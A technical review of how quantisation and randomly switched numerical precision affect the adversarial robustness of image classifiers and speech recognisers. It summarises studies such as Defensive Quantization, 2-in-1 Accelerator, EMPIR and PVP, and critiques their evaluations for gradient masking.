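Q(x, n) = round((2ⁿ − 1) · x) / (2ⁿ − 1)

With two bits, the levels are 0, 0.333, 0.667 and 1. The software quantises 0.40 by multiplying it by 3 to get 1.2, rounding that to 1 and dividing by 3, which gives 0.333. Three bits give 0.429, and with eight bits 0.40 stays the same because it is one of the 256 levels. Before quantising, the software rescales numbers that lie outside the range and clips any that exceed the top level.

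Engineers can round a network's weights and activations after ordinary training, or round them in the forward pass during training (quantisation-aware training). Only quantisation-aware training changes how the network is trained, but studies of rounding after training also show how much robustness the network keeps once rounded.

Rounding is awkward for training because its output is a staircase. The derivative is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps, so no useful gradient gets past it. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which rounds in the forward pass and treats the derivative as 1 in the backward pass. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, write it as

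y = x + stop_gradient(Q(x) − x)

In the forward pass the two x terms cancel, so y equals Q(x). The backward pass treats the bracket as a constant, so the gradient with respect to x equals the gradient with respect to y.

As in mixed precision, the framework keeps a full-precision copy of each weight. Suppose the copy is 0.51, which two-bit rounding turns into 0.667. If the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the update lowers the copy to 0.49, and the next forward pass uses 0.333. Smaller updates add up in the copy until it crosses a rounding threshold.

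An attacker can use the same estimator to get gradients through rounded activations. These gradients are approximate, so an attack that relies on them may fail where a better attack would succeed.

### How rounding changes a perturbation

Rounding can erase a small perturbation, or it can enlarge it by pushing a value over a threshold. For example, rounding pixels to four bits puts the levels 17 apart on the 0–255 scale (0, 17, 34, 51 and so on). Suppose an attacker raises a pixel by the usual budget of 8. A pixel that starts at 34 goes to 42 and rounds back to 34, so the change is erased. A pixel that starts at 35 goes to 43, which rounds to 51 instead of 34, so the change of 8 becomes a change of 17.

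Seventeen pixel values round to 34, and the attacker can push eight of them up to the next level. Each of those eight moves by 17, so the average change over all 17 values is still 8. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument therefore still applies, because a unit's sum grows by the same amount on average. The mean squared change more than doubles, from 64 to 136.

This calculation assumes that values are spread evenly between the levels, which may not hold inside a network. Lin and colleagues rounded the output of a Wide ResNet's first convolutional layer to three bits and compared 128 CIFAR-10 images with their attacked versions. Rounding reduced the relative difference between the two for attack budgets up to about 3/255 and increased it for larger ones. The reduction at small budgets suggests that many activations lay well away from a threshold, perhaps near zero.

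A small perturbation also tends to grow from layer to layer until it is large enough to cross thresholds. This effect, called error amplification, was worse with fewer bits in a VGG-16 network. As a result, ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to a quantised network's robustness. Rounding a Wide ResNet's activations to five bits barely changed its accuracy on unaltered images, from 94.8% to 94.7%, but reduced its accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 from 39.3% to 30.2%.

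*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) found that quantisation-aware training gave only modest tolerance to random noise, and that a small network tolerated more noise with eight bits than with four. Adding noise during training raised the study's measure of tolerance by a factor of 6 to 19, depending on the network. Combining noise training with quantisation brought no further gain.

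### What the penalty gives and what the bits give

Lin and colleagues' method, Defensive Quantization, tries to stop perturbations from growing. It limits each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs. For a linear layer this is the norm ‖W‖ from the argument about initial weights. If the constant is at most 1 in every layer, a perturbation cannot grow on its way through the network. The method adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

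L = L_CE + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The sum runs over the weight matrices, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero for a matrix whose columns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and such a matrix doesn't lengthen any vector. The number β sets how much the penalty counts relative to the cross-entropy loss.

Lin and colleagues applied standard training to a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, rounding the activations and keeping the weights at full precision. The table gives accuracy in per cent under FGSM at 8/255. The last column is the average accuracy of the five quantised networks in each row.

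| β | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits | Quantised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 39.3 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 14.1 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 16.2 |
| 0.0003 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 41.1 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 39.3 | 40.7 |
| 0.0006 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 45.7 |
| 0.001 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 50.9 |

The penalty alone raised the full-precision network's accuracy by 9.8 points, from 39.3% to 49.1%. Rounding added at most another 2.7 points, based on comparing the best of five bit widths with a single full-precision network. Averaged over the five widths, rounding changed accuracy by −1.1, 0.0 and +1.8 points at the three values of β. There is only one result for each combination of bit width and β, so differences of this size may be noise.

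The penalty matters more to someone who has to quantise anyway. Rounding alone lowered accuracy under attack by 9 to 31 points, and adding the penalty removed most of that loss. But the penalty changes the training objective, so it is not a framework-level setting. Lin and colleagues also changed the architecture by altering how the ResNet combines its branches.

In a separate test with four-bit activations, accuracy under attack peaked at a β of 0.002 and then slowly declined. Lin and colleagues used that value, with one-bit activations, in their tests against stronger attacks. At 8/255, the defended network had 53% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 39% for the ordinary one. Under ten-step PGD, the figures were 4% and 1%, so the gain fell from 14 percentage points to 3.

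The black-box results are mixed. Against PGD perturbations generated on a separately trained VGG-16, the ordinary network kept 64% accuracy and the defended one 50%. This contradicts the paper's claim that the method consistently improves black-box robustness, although it did help adversarially trained networks.

These one-bit activations matched full precision on unaltered images, which would be a remarkable result even without the robustness. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, tried to replicate the method and got worse results than Lin and colleagues had reported, but give no figures.

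### Five attacks on the same networks

Bernhard and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that quantisation can mask gradients. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one to four bits, rounding either the weights alone or both weights and activations, and left the input layer and the last layer unrounded. They then used five attacks:

- FGSM.
- The basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start.
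- The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which uses gradients to look for the smallest Euclidean change that causes an error.
- SPSA, which uses no gradients and estimates the slope of the loss from random changes to all pixels at once.
- ZOO, which also uses no gradients and estimates the slope one pixel at a time.

The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Full precision | Weights, 1 bit | Weights and activations, 1 bit | Weights and activations, 4 bits |
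|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 88 | 79 | 88 |
| FGSM | 12 | 11 | 66 | 18 |
| BIM | 7 | 7 | 66 | 6 |
| CW | 3 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| SPSA | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ZOO | 0 | 0 | 56 | 73 |

Rounding only the weights made practically no difference. With one-bit weights and activations, the network looked robust to FGSM and BIM, but it kept only 16% accuracy under the gradient-free SPSA attack, a typical sign of gradient masking. BIM also did no better than FGSM despite taking many steps instead of one, which also suggests masking.

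ZOO fails for a different reason. To estimate the slope at a pixel, it raises and lowers the pixel by a tiny amount h and divides the difference in the results by 2h. If no activation crosses a threshold, the difference is exactly zero and the attack gets no information about how to change the pixel. If an activation crosses one, the estimate becomes very large. With h = 0.0001, for instance, a jump of one third gives a slope of about 1,700. SPSA works better because its method suits noisy functions, and CW avoids the problem by using the straight-through estimator.

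The one-bit network may still have been slightly harder to fool. CW needed an average Euclidean change of 0.78 against it, compared with 0.58 for the full-precision network. However, when ZOO did succeed against the one-bit network, its changes averaged only 0.1, so CW was not finding the smallest changes that worked. The one-bit network also misclassified 21% of unaltered images, compared with 11% for the full-precision network.

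### Rescaling the logits

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, examined binary networks, whose weights can only be −1 or 1. They traced the gradient masking in these networks partly to very large logits, which make the gradient vanish, as in defensive distillation.

Their attack uses the same kind of remedy and multiplies all the logits by a positive number before computing the loss. They also call this number β, but it is unrelated to Lin and colleagues' penalty. It has to be small enough to move the probabilities away from 0 and 1, but not so small that it makes the gradient vanish itself.

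One of the two methods for choosing β first rescales the logits so that their average response to the pixels is 1. It then caps β so that the correct class's probability stays below 0.99. With ten classes, any β below about 6.8/γ guarantees this, where γ is the gap between the highest and lowest logits. For a gap of 500, this limit is about 0.014. The other method searches a range of values for the β at which the loss curves most sharply.

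The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255, before and after rescaling. All four networks had standard training.

| Network | What is binary | Ordinary PGD | PGD with rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | weights | 26.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | weights | 47.32% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | weights and activations | 8.57% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | weights and activations | 78.01% | 0.01% |

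Repeating ordinary PGD from 20 random starting points was not enough to expose the problem, as the last network still kept 59.26% accuracy. The DLR loss worked much better, reducing accuracy to zero for the ResNet-18 with binary weights and to 4.57% for the one with binary weights and activations. Square, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, left that second network with 21.45%. AutoAttack would expose most of the masking in such networks, but removing the last few points of accuracy requires an attack that adjusts the scale.

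Gupta and Ajanthan found masking in networks with binary weights, where Bernhard and colleagues had found none, probably because Gupta and Ajanthan made every layer binary. They report no masking in their ImageNet networks, which kept the first and last layers in floating point and had extra scaling factors. A last layer in floating point can keep the logits at a normal size.

### 8-bit networks on small devices

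Microcontrollers in products such as doorbells and industrial sensors often run 8-bit networks, which engineers usually round after training. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, attacked such networks directly and also with perturbations made on the 32-bit originals. Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 network classified 88.3% of images correctly in 32 bits and 87.5% in 8 bits. Under attack, the accuracies were:

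| Attack | 32-bit network | 8-bit network, attacked directly | 8-bit network, perturbations from the 32-bit one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square (ℓ∞) | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | not run | 9.8% |

The 8-bit network resisted direct attacks very well, and ZOO did not change a single pixel of the images. Perturbations made on the 32-bit network worked far better against it, which again points to masking. Costa and Pinto also estimated gradients by making small changes to the input, and found that 70% of the estimates were zero in the 32-bit network and 88% in the 8-bit one.

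They nevertheless concluded that 8-bit networks are generally more robust because rounding moves the boundary between classes further from the images. Their evidence was that the Boundary attack needed an average Euclidean change of 1.38 to fool the 8-bit network and only 0.19 to fool the 32-bit one. Their own AutoAttack result is evidence against this, because the 8-bit network withstood perturbations with an average length of 0.17 on fewer than one image in ten. For most images, the boundary was therefore much closer than the Boundary attack result suggested.

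An attacker doesn't need the original weights to exploit this. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker can feed images to a device and see only the predicted class. They labelled 50,000 images this way and trained a full-precision copy of the model on the labels. The copy agreed with the device on about five images in six. Collecting the labels would take between half an hour and three and a half hours, depending on the microcontroller.

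Huckelberry and colleagues then ran PGD on the copy at 8/255 and tested the real networks on the perturbed images. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0% for the 8-bit network and from 84.8% to 40.2% for the 32-bit network. With 1,000 test images, a difference of two points is within the sampling error, so the 8-bit network had no measurable advantage.

Huckelberry and colleagues describe the attack as specific to quantised hardware because other attacks outperform it on 32-bit networks. A simpler explanation is that the 8-bit and 32-bit networks are about equally fragile and that direct attacks on the 8-bit network fail.

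### Adversarial training with rounding in the forward pass

The networks above with near-zero accuracy under attack all had standard training, so they had no robustness to compare. Adversarial training gives a more useful test. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues adversarially trained three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD, without their penalty. Two had two-bit activations. Before rounding, one limited its activations with ReLU6, which caps ReLU at 6, and the other used the hyperbolic tangent, as in an earlier defence by Adnan Rakin and colleagues.

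| Activations | Unaltered images | PGD on the network itself | PGD from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.5% | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| 2 bits, hyperbolic tangent | 81.6% | 71.0% | 61.6% |
| 2 bits, ReLU6 | 79.0% | 48.9% | 59.4% |

The 20-point gain with the hyperbolic tangent is gradient masking, since perturbations made on another network were more effective than those made on the network itself. There was no sign of masking with ReLU6, where rounding lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points and accuracy on unaltered images by 4.5 points.

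Gupta and Ajanthan got a similar result with binary weights and full-precision activations. They trained ResNet-18 networks with seven-step PGD, using three methods to make the weights binary. Under the strongest attack on each network, the full-precision network kept 47.2% accuracy and the binary ones kept between 39.3% and 42.1%. The binary networks probably did worse because binary weights reduce what a network can represent. Mądry and colleagues had found that adversarial training needs larger networks than standard training does.

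Adding Defensive Quantization, with one-bit activations and the penalty, to adversarial training raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 from 44% to 50%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 86.6% to 87.5%. The six-point gain under PGD probably comes from the penalty. Lin and colleagues did not report an adversarially trained network with the penalty and full precision, but in their FGSM tests the penalty accounted for most of the gain, and two-bit rounding without it made adversarial training slightly worse.

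### Rounding the weights after adversarial training

Rounding to eight bits after adversarial training does little harm. In Costa and Pinto's tests, rounding lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images from 82.2% to 81.8%. They counted a defence as successful if accuracy fell by less than 20 points, and by that measure any training defence that protected the 32-bit network against a given attack also protected the 8-bit one.

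Rounding weights to three bits can remove most of a network's accuracy. When Song and colleagues did this to an adversarially trained Wide ResNet, its accuracy fell from 66.8% to 17.9% under PGD and from 87.3% to 19.8% on unaltered images. A network with standard training lost less accuracy on unaltered images, falling from 95.0% to 47.9%.

To see why, let W be a layer's weights, ΔW the rounding error, x the input and Δx the attacker's change. The layer's output then changes by

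(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − Wx = WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

The first term comes from the attack and the second from rounding. The third is usually much smaller. Three bits give eight levels, so if these are evenly spaced between the largest negative and largest positive weights, the rounding error can reach 14% of the largest weight. With eight bits it is at most 0.4%. Song and colleagues found that the norm of ΔW was above 2 in the last layer of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, higher than in their other networks.

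They also proposed a defence that stretches the weights of the last few layers with a logarithmic curve after training. One three-bit network treated this way kept 86.9% accuracy under PGD but only 23.1% under CW. FGSM perturbations made on another network were more effective against it than those made on the network itself. The paper presents the stretching as a form of gradient masking, so the 86.9% does not measure robustness.

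In the follow-up paper *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, Song, Ranjan and Li (2021) chose the number of bits separately for each layer. Their procedure starts with one bit and adds more until the norm of the rounded weights exceeds that of the original weights by at most 10% and the norm of the rounding error is below a threshold chosen by hand. It also chooses between evenly spaced levels and logarithmic ones, which are closer together near zero.

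For CIFAR-10 it chose logarithmic levels throughout. The first two layers and the last got four bits, nine layers in the middle got two and the remaining 20 got three. That is 2.8 bits per layer on average, fewer than in the uniform three-bit versions, but the results were far better:

| Weights | Unaltered images | PGD on the network itself | PGD from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.3% | 46.8% | 80.6% |
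| 3 bits, even levels | 19.8% | 17.7% | 16.5% |
| 3 bits, logarithmic levels | 33.9% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Bits chosen per layer | 81.8% | 48.6% | 75.7% |

The last network scored 1.8 points higher than the full-precision network under direct PGD, but 5.5 points lower on unaltered images and 4.9 points lower against perturbations generated on another network. This suggests that the gain came from slight gradient masking or chance. The method preserves robustness well at very low precision, but these results do not show that it increases robustness.

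Song and colleagues wrote in 2020 that combining adversarial training with quantisation-aware training gave worse results than adversarial training alone, but they gave no figures. *Recti-Q* (2026), a study of quantised vision systems for robots, notes that robust quantisation-aware training typically needs the full training data and compute-intensive retraining.

### Certified training with 8-bit integers

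Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) trained and certified the 8-bit network itself in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, because a certificate covers only the number format that the verifier accounted for. They adapted interval bound propagation (IBP) to integers. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so rounding both ends of an interval gives valid bounds on the rounded values. In training, they used the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding step.

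Integers also make an exact check possible. If the intervals are too wide to certify an image, the verifier searches for an adversarial example with PGD. If it finds none, it splits the input range in two and repeats the process on each half. There are finitely many integer inputs, so the process must end with either a proof or an adversarial example. Lechner and colleagues stopped the verifier after 20 seconds per image, and the splitting resolved less than 1% of the images.

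Their budgets were one and four integer steps of the input, or roughly 1/255 and 4/255 for 8-bit pixels. Certified accuracy was:

| Dataset | Unaltered images | Budget of 1 | Budget of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
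| CIFAR-10, weight decay 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

The best earlier results for quantised networks at a budget of 4 were 53% on MNIST and 36% on Fashion-MNIST, so the improvement is large. On CIFAR-10, however, the network was either fairly accurate or certifiably robust, but not both. Full-precision networks reach about 35% certified accuracy there at 8/255, which is twice the budget. Quantisation doesn't explain all of the gap, because the architectures and tuning also differ.

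Lechner and colleagues traced the failure to the limited range of 8-bit activations. Many of the wide intervals in certified training reach the top or bottom of that range, where the software clips them. A clipped value has a gradient of zero, so the network stops learning from it. They suggest letting the range adapt to the intervals. Shi and colleagues' initialiser might also help, because it keeps the intervals narrow at the start of training.

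## Changing the precision at random

Running a network at a randomly chosen bit-width makes it harder to attack, because a perturbation made at one width often fails at another. On CIFAR-10, this method raised robust accuracy by 14 percentage points against attackers who guessed the width and by 9 against attackers who averaged over all widths. In speech recognition, attackers who averaged over floating-point formats completely removed the protection gained from switching between them.

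### Why an attack can fail at another bit-width

In *2-in-1 Accelerator*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a PreActResNet-18 (a variant of ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 and quantised it to several bit-widths. They generated perturbations at each bit-width with 20-step PGD and an ℓ∞ version of the CW attack, then tested them at every bit-width.

When the attack and the network used the same low bit width, robust accuracy was notably lower than at full precision, as in other studies of quantisation. The attack was less effective when the two bit widths differed, even slightly. Averaged over the bit widths, robust accuracy was higher than that of the full-precision networks, which scored 51.2% after seven-step PGD training and 47.1% after FGSM training with random starting points.

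Rounding can produce this effect because the thresholds between levels lie in different places at different widths. Suppose an attack raises an activation from 0.16 to 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale:

| Width | 0.16 becomes | 0.18 becomes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 bits | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 4 bits | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

An attack fitted to the two-bit network could rely on this activation, but the same change has no effect at three bits. A draft of *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) adds that the attacker's gradients contain no information about the mismatch. The straight-through estimator gives a usable slope at one bit width but does not capture how rounding differs between two widths.

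This explanation works well at two to four bits but poorly at eight or more, where rounding moves a value by at most 0.2% of its range while the attacker can move each pixel by 3%. In Costa and Pinto's tests with standard training, AutoAttack perturbations made on the 32-bit network worked almost as well on the 8-bit version.

### The training algorithm

Fu and colleagues call their method random precision switch. Its training differs from ordinary adversarial training in two ways: the network's bit-width changes from batch to batch, and each width has its own batch-normalisation statistics. For each batch, the program does the following:

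1. It draws a bit-width q at random from a set, by default 4 to 16 bits.
2. It rounds the weights and activations to q bits.
3. It starts the perturbation at zero or at a random point and takes seven PGD steps, using gradients from the q-bit network.
4. It updates the stored weights with the gradient of the q-bit network's loss on the perturbed images.

All widths share the same stored weights, but each has its own normalisation statistics. Step 3 uses the statistics for width q, and training updates only that set. Fu and colleagues separated the statistics partly to make attacks transfer less well between widths. Separating them increased the differences between widths, especially at high precision, where rounding changes little. Much of the protection at high precision may therefore come from the separate statistics rather than from rounding.

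When the trained network runs, the program picks a bit width at random for each input and rounds the weights and activations to that width. It needs to store only one set of weights, and an engineer can give up some robustness to save energy by narrowing the set of widths.

Random bit-widths alone would count as a framework-level setting, but keeping separate statistics for each width adds parts to the network. A fair test would also include a version trained with shared statistics. An ordinary GPU has no arithmetic for widths such as 5 or 11 bits, so it has to simulate them and saves no time. Fu and colleagues designed a chip for such widths and estimated its speed and energy use by simulation.

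Fu and several of the same colleagues had presented the idea a few months earlier in *Double-Win Quant* (2021). That paper reports that attacks transfer poorly between widths even when an adversarially trained network is rounded only after training. It uses random widths both in training and at run time, and reports large gains over full-precision networks.

### Results with and without switching

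The next table compares full-precision adversarial training with the random-width version. All figures are percentages. The networks for the first three datasets were trained with seven-step PGD and tested against 20-step PGD at 8/255. The ImageNet network was trained with "free" adversarial training and tested against ten-step PGD at 4/255. The attacker and the defender each drew a width at random. SVHN is a dataset of photographs of house numbers.

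| Dataset and network | Unaltered images, without | Unaltered images, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 82.0 | 82.2 | 51.2 | 65.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32 | 85.3 | 81.5 | 54.6 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 56.3 | 56.2 | 28.0 | 41.7 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32 | 60.4 | 58.4 | 31.1 | 40.5 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 51.5 | 61.8 |
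| SVHN, WideResNet-32 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 54.4 | 65.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60.2 | 64.6 | 32.8 | 42.9 |

The gains under PGD range from 9 to 14 points, far more than seed noise could explain. But the attacker in these tests rarely attacked the network the defender then ran. If the set contains all 13 whole-number bit widths from 4 to 16, the attacker's and defender's independent random draws match only one time in 13.

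These scores are therefore close to what a transfer attack would give. On CIFAR-10, the PreActResNet-18 without switching scores within a point of Lin and colleagues' full-precision ResNet-18 under direct PGD, and with switching it scores within a point of that ResNet-18 under perturbations from another network.

Fu and colleagues defend their use of an attacker that picks a bit width at random by arguing that the defender's random choice is as likely to favour the defence as the attacker's is to favour the attack. That would be reasonable if the attacker had to choose a single width, but an attacker doesn't have to.

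### A worked example with two widths

Suppose a defender switches at random between 4 and 8 bits, and the correct class leads by 3 at both widths. The attacker can push three pixels up or down by the full budget. Raising them changes the lead as follows, and lowering them does the opposite:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| 8 bits | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Average | −3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

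An attack fitted to one width pushes each pixel in the direction that lowers the lead there. An attack on the average uses the last row and raises all three pixels. A negative lead means that the network misclassifies the image:

| Attack fitted to | Pixels 1, 2, 3 | Lead at 4 bits | Lead at 8 bits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | up, up, down | −3 | 3 | 50% |
| 8 bits | up, down, up | 3 | −3 | 50% |
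| The average | up, up, up | −1 | −1 | 100% |

If most test images behaved like this one, measured robust accuracy would be about 50% under single-width attacks and almost zero under an attack on the average.

Switching can also give real protection. If the lead had started at 5 instead of 3, an attack fitted to one width would still succeed at that width, but the attack on the average would leave a lead of 1 at both. No perturbation could then succeed at both widths, so the best attack would target one width and succeed half the time. A thorough test therefore runs the averaged attack and every single-width attack on each image and keeps whichever succeeds most often.

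Even this protection disappears if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one error. If each try has a 50% chance of causing an error, at least one of three tries will succeed 87.5% of the time.

### How much of the gain survives averaging

Fu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, E-PGD, which runs PGD on the network's average output over all the widths in the set. The table gives the PreActResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent.

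| Attack | Without switching | With switching | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, random width | 51.17 | 65.15 | 13.98 |
| E-PGD, 20 steps, average of all widths | 51.17 | 60.14 | 8.97 |
| AutoAttack, random width | 47.18 | 54.56 | 7.38 |
| CW, random width | 57.88 | 71.44 | 13.56 |
| Bandits, random width | 59.75 | 71.75 | 12.00 |

Averaging removed about a third of the gain. It had a similar effect on CIFAR-100, where it cut the gain from 13.8 points to 9.6. Running E-PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 made almost no difference.

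The remaining nine points are not a reliable estimate of the gain, because even without averaging gradients, AutoAttack reduced accuracy further than E-PGD did. Part of AutoAttack's advantage may come from running several attacks in turn, which gives it several chances against a random defence. Fu and colleagues do not report the obvious next test, AutoAttack with gradients averaged over all widths. If averaging lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by five points, as it did under PGD, the gain would shrink to about two points.

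That test would be straightforward because the attacker can compute the average exactly by running every width once per step, whereas against most randomised defences an attacker has to estimate it from a sample of draws. With 13 widths, each attack step takes 13 times as long.

Bandits is a gradient-free attack, and Fu and colleagues take its weak results as evidence that switching precision does not mask gradients. But Bandits compares outputs for slightly different images, so random switching can disturb it, as it probably disturbed the Square attack on Boytsov and colleagues' ensemble. The results at a larger perturbation budget also suggest masking. When the budget rose from 8/255 to 12/255, accuracy under Bandits fell by 13.7 points without switching and by only 1.2 points with it.

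### Training or switching

Training at random precision could make the weights more robust, or it could only prepare the network to switch precision at inference. Fu and colleagues change training and inference together in their accuracy tables, so those results do not separate the two effects.

Other results suggest that most of the gain comes from switching widths. Attacks transferred poorly between widths even in networks trained without random widths. The draft of the paper also compares several sets of widths and finds that a wider range gives more robustness, which it attributes to a lower chance that the attacker guesses the right width. That benefit depends on hiding the width, and an attacker who covers the whole set doesn't need to guess.

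ImageNet is a possible exception. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by 4.4 points with free adversarial training and by 7.8 points with FGSM training. Hiding the precision from an attacker cannot explain these gains, because the images were not attacked, so either the training produced a better network or the baseline was poorly tuned. Both baselines used training methods designed to save time, which leaves more room for improvement.

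Testing networks trained normally and networks trained at random precisions, each with a fixed and with a random precision at run time, would separate the effect of training from the effect of switching. Attacks on the fixed-precision networks, made at the precision they run at, would show how much the training contributes. For the networks that switch, attacks averaged over the possible precisions would show how much more robustness switching adds.

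### EMPIR, a vote between precisions

*EMPIR* (Sen et al., 2020), an earlier defence, combined precisions without randomness. It trained several networks at different precisions and classified each image by a vote among them. For CIFAR-10, one network used full precision, another used 4-bit weights with 2-bit activations, and a third used 2 bits for both. Low-precision networks need little compute, so the ensemble used less than 25% more than a single full-precision network. The paper reported higher accuracy under all four white-box attacks tested, and better results than full-precision ensembles with the same number of networks.

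Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined and broke thirteen published defences, including EMPIR, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They noted that Sen and colleagues had applied standard gradient-based attacks to the ensemble but had not analysed attacks designed for it. They suspected gradient masking, since rounding has no useful derivative. They planned to run gradient descent on the whole ensemble at once and make sure that gradients passed correctly through every part.

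Such an ensemble is also easier to attack, in one respect, than a network that switches precision at random. A majority vote among three networks fails once two of them agree on the same wrong class, so the attack does not have to work at every precision. A public notebook, *evaluation 12 EMPIR.ipynb*, re-implements the re-examination with the original CIFAR-10 networks and can serve as a starting point for building a similar ensemble.

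### Random floating-point formats in speech recognition

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) applies random precision to speech recognition, picking FP32, FP16 or BF16 at random for each recording at inference. It doesn't change training or the weights, so any protection comes from the run-time arithmetic.

In these targeted attacks, the attacker adds quiet noise to a recording so that the system transcribes a chosen phrase instead of the spoken words. Pizarro and colleagues made 100 such recordings for each attack on each network, using a speech version of CW and a second attack that hides the noise below the threshold of human hearing. The table covers four networks trained in FP32 on English speech and shows how often the CW attack failed to produce the exact phrase. The last column gives the word error rate relative to the attacker's phrase,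 where zero means the attack succeeded completely.

| Network | Run in FP32 | Run in FP16 | Run in BF16 | Random format | Word errors, random format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0% | 28% | 83% | 38.9% | 10.9% |
| seq2seq | 0% | 48% | 77% | 41.2% | 18.5% |
| Transformer | 0% | 35% | 57% | 31.3% | 23.9% |
| Whisper | 0% | 72% | 61% | 43.8% | 47.3% |

The attacker made these recordings in FP32, which random switching picks a third of the time. An attack almost always works in the format it was made in, so switching can stop at most about two-thirds of attempts.

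Many of the failures were also minor. Against the CTC network, 39% of attacks missed the exact phrase, but the word error rate was only 11%, so the transcripts still contained most of the attacker's words. And a failed attack does not mean the system transcribed the original speech correctly, because these measures compare the transcript only with the attacker's phrase.

Such small rounding differences probably matter because CW looks for the smallest noise that works, so it tends to stop just past the point of success, where a slight change in the arithmetic can make the attack fail. An attacker could try adding a little more noise as a safety margin, even without averaging over formats.

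Switching precision at random was harmless for most networks on ordinary speech. The exception was a seq2seq network trained in FP16, whose word error rate on clear recordings was 2.9% in FP16, 5.8% in BF16 and 3.8% on average with random formats.

Pizarro and colleagues also trained each network in FP16 and BF16. The BF16-trained networks tended to be the most robust when the format changed, but this does not show that BF16 training produces robust weights, because attacks that matched the format always succeeded against the English BF16-trained networks. BF16 is also the coarsest of the three formats, so moving an attack from BF16 to either of the others changes the rounding a lot, while moving one from FP32 does so only if the new format is BF16.

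### Detecting attacks, and what an informed attacker recovers

Differences between the formats' transcripts can also reveal an attack. Pizarro and colleagues transcribed each recording in all three formats and averaged the word error rates between the three pairs of transcripts. Ordinary speech gives an average near zero, so they flagged recordings whose average was unusual compared with a sample of ordinary speech.

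They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary recording. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On English speech, AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 for the CTC and seq2seq networks, but only between 0.75 and 0.86 for Transformer and Whisper. DistriBlock, an earlier detector that uses the network's uncertainty about each word or word fragment, did better on ten of the twelve networks.

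Changing the precision at random did not stop an attacker who knew about it. Pizarro and colleagues attacked three German CTC networks by minimising the average loss over FP32, FP16 and BF16. Every attack produced exactly the chosen phrase, and the detector's AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.48.

The informed attacks added only slightly louder noise than ordinary CW attacks on the same networks. The ordinary attacks had a signal-to-noise ratio of 19 to 20 decibels, where a higher number means quieter noise. The informed attacks had 17 to 19 decibels, although they ran for only 1,000 steps instead of 4,000.

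Combining the method with DistriBlock made attacks much more audible. In the version that measured uncertainty in all three formats, the informed attacker had to add enough noise to lower the speech-to-noise ratio to between −0.5 and 3.6 decibels, where zero means the noise is as strong as the speech. The detector did no better than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53, so the remaining protection depends on a person listening to the recording.

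## Changing the kernels that do the arithmetic

Switching from one ordinary kernel to another almost never changes a trained network's predictions, and during training it has about the same effect as a new random seed. Some researchers have deliberately used hardware that makes much larger arithmetic errors. Their networks withstood some weak attacks better and others far worse. Only one group appears to have tested arithmetic errors during training, by running a GPU below its normal voltage. They report more robust networks, but not how much the results vary between runs.

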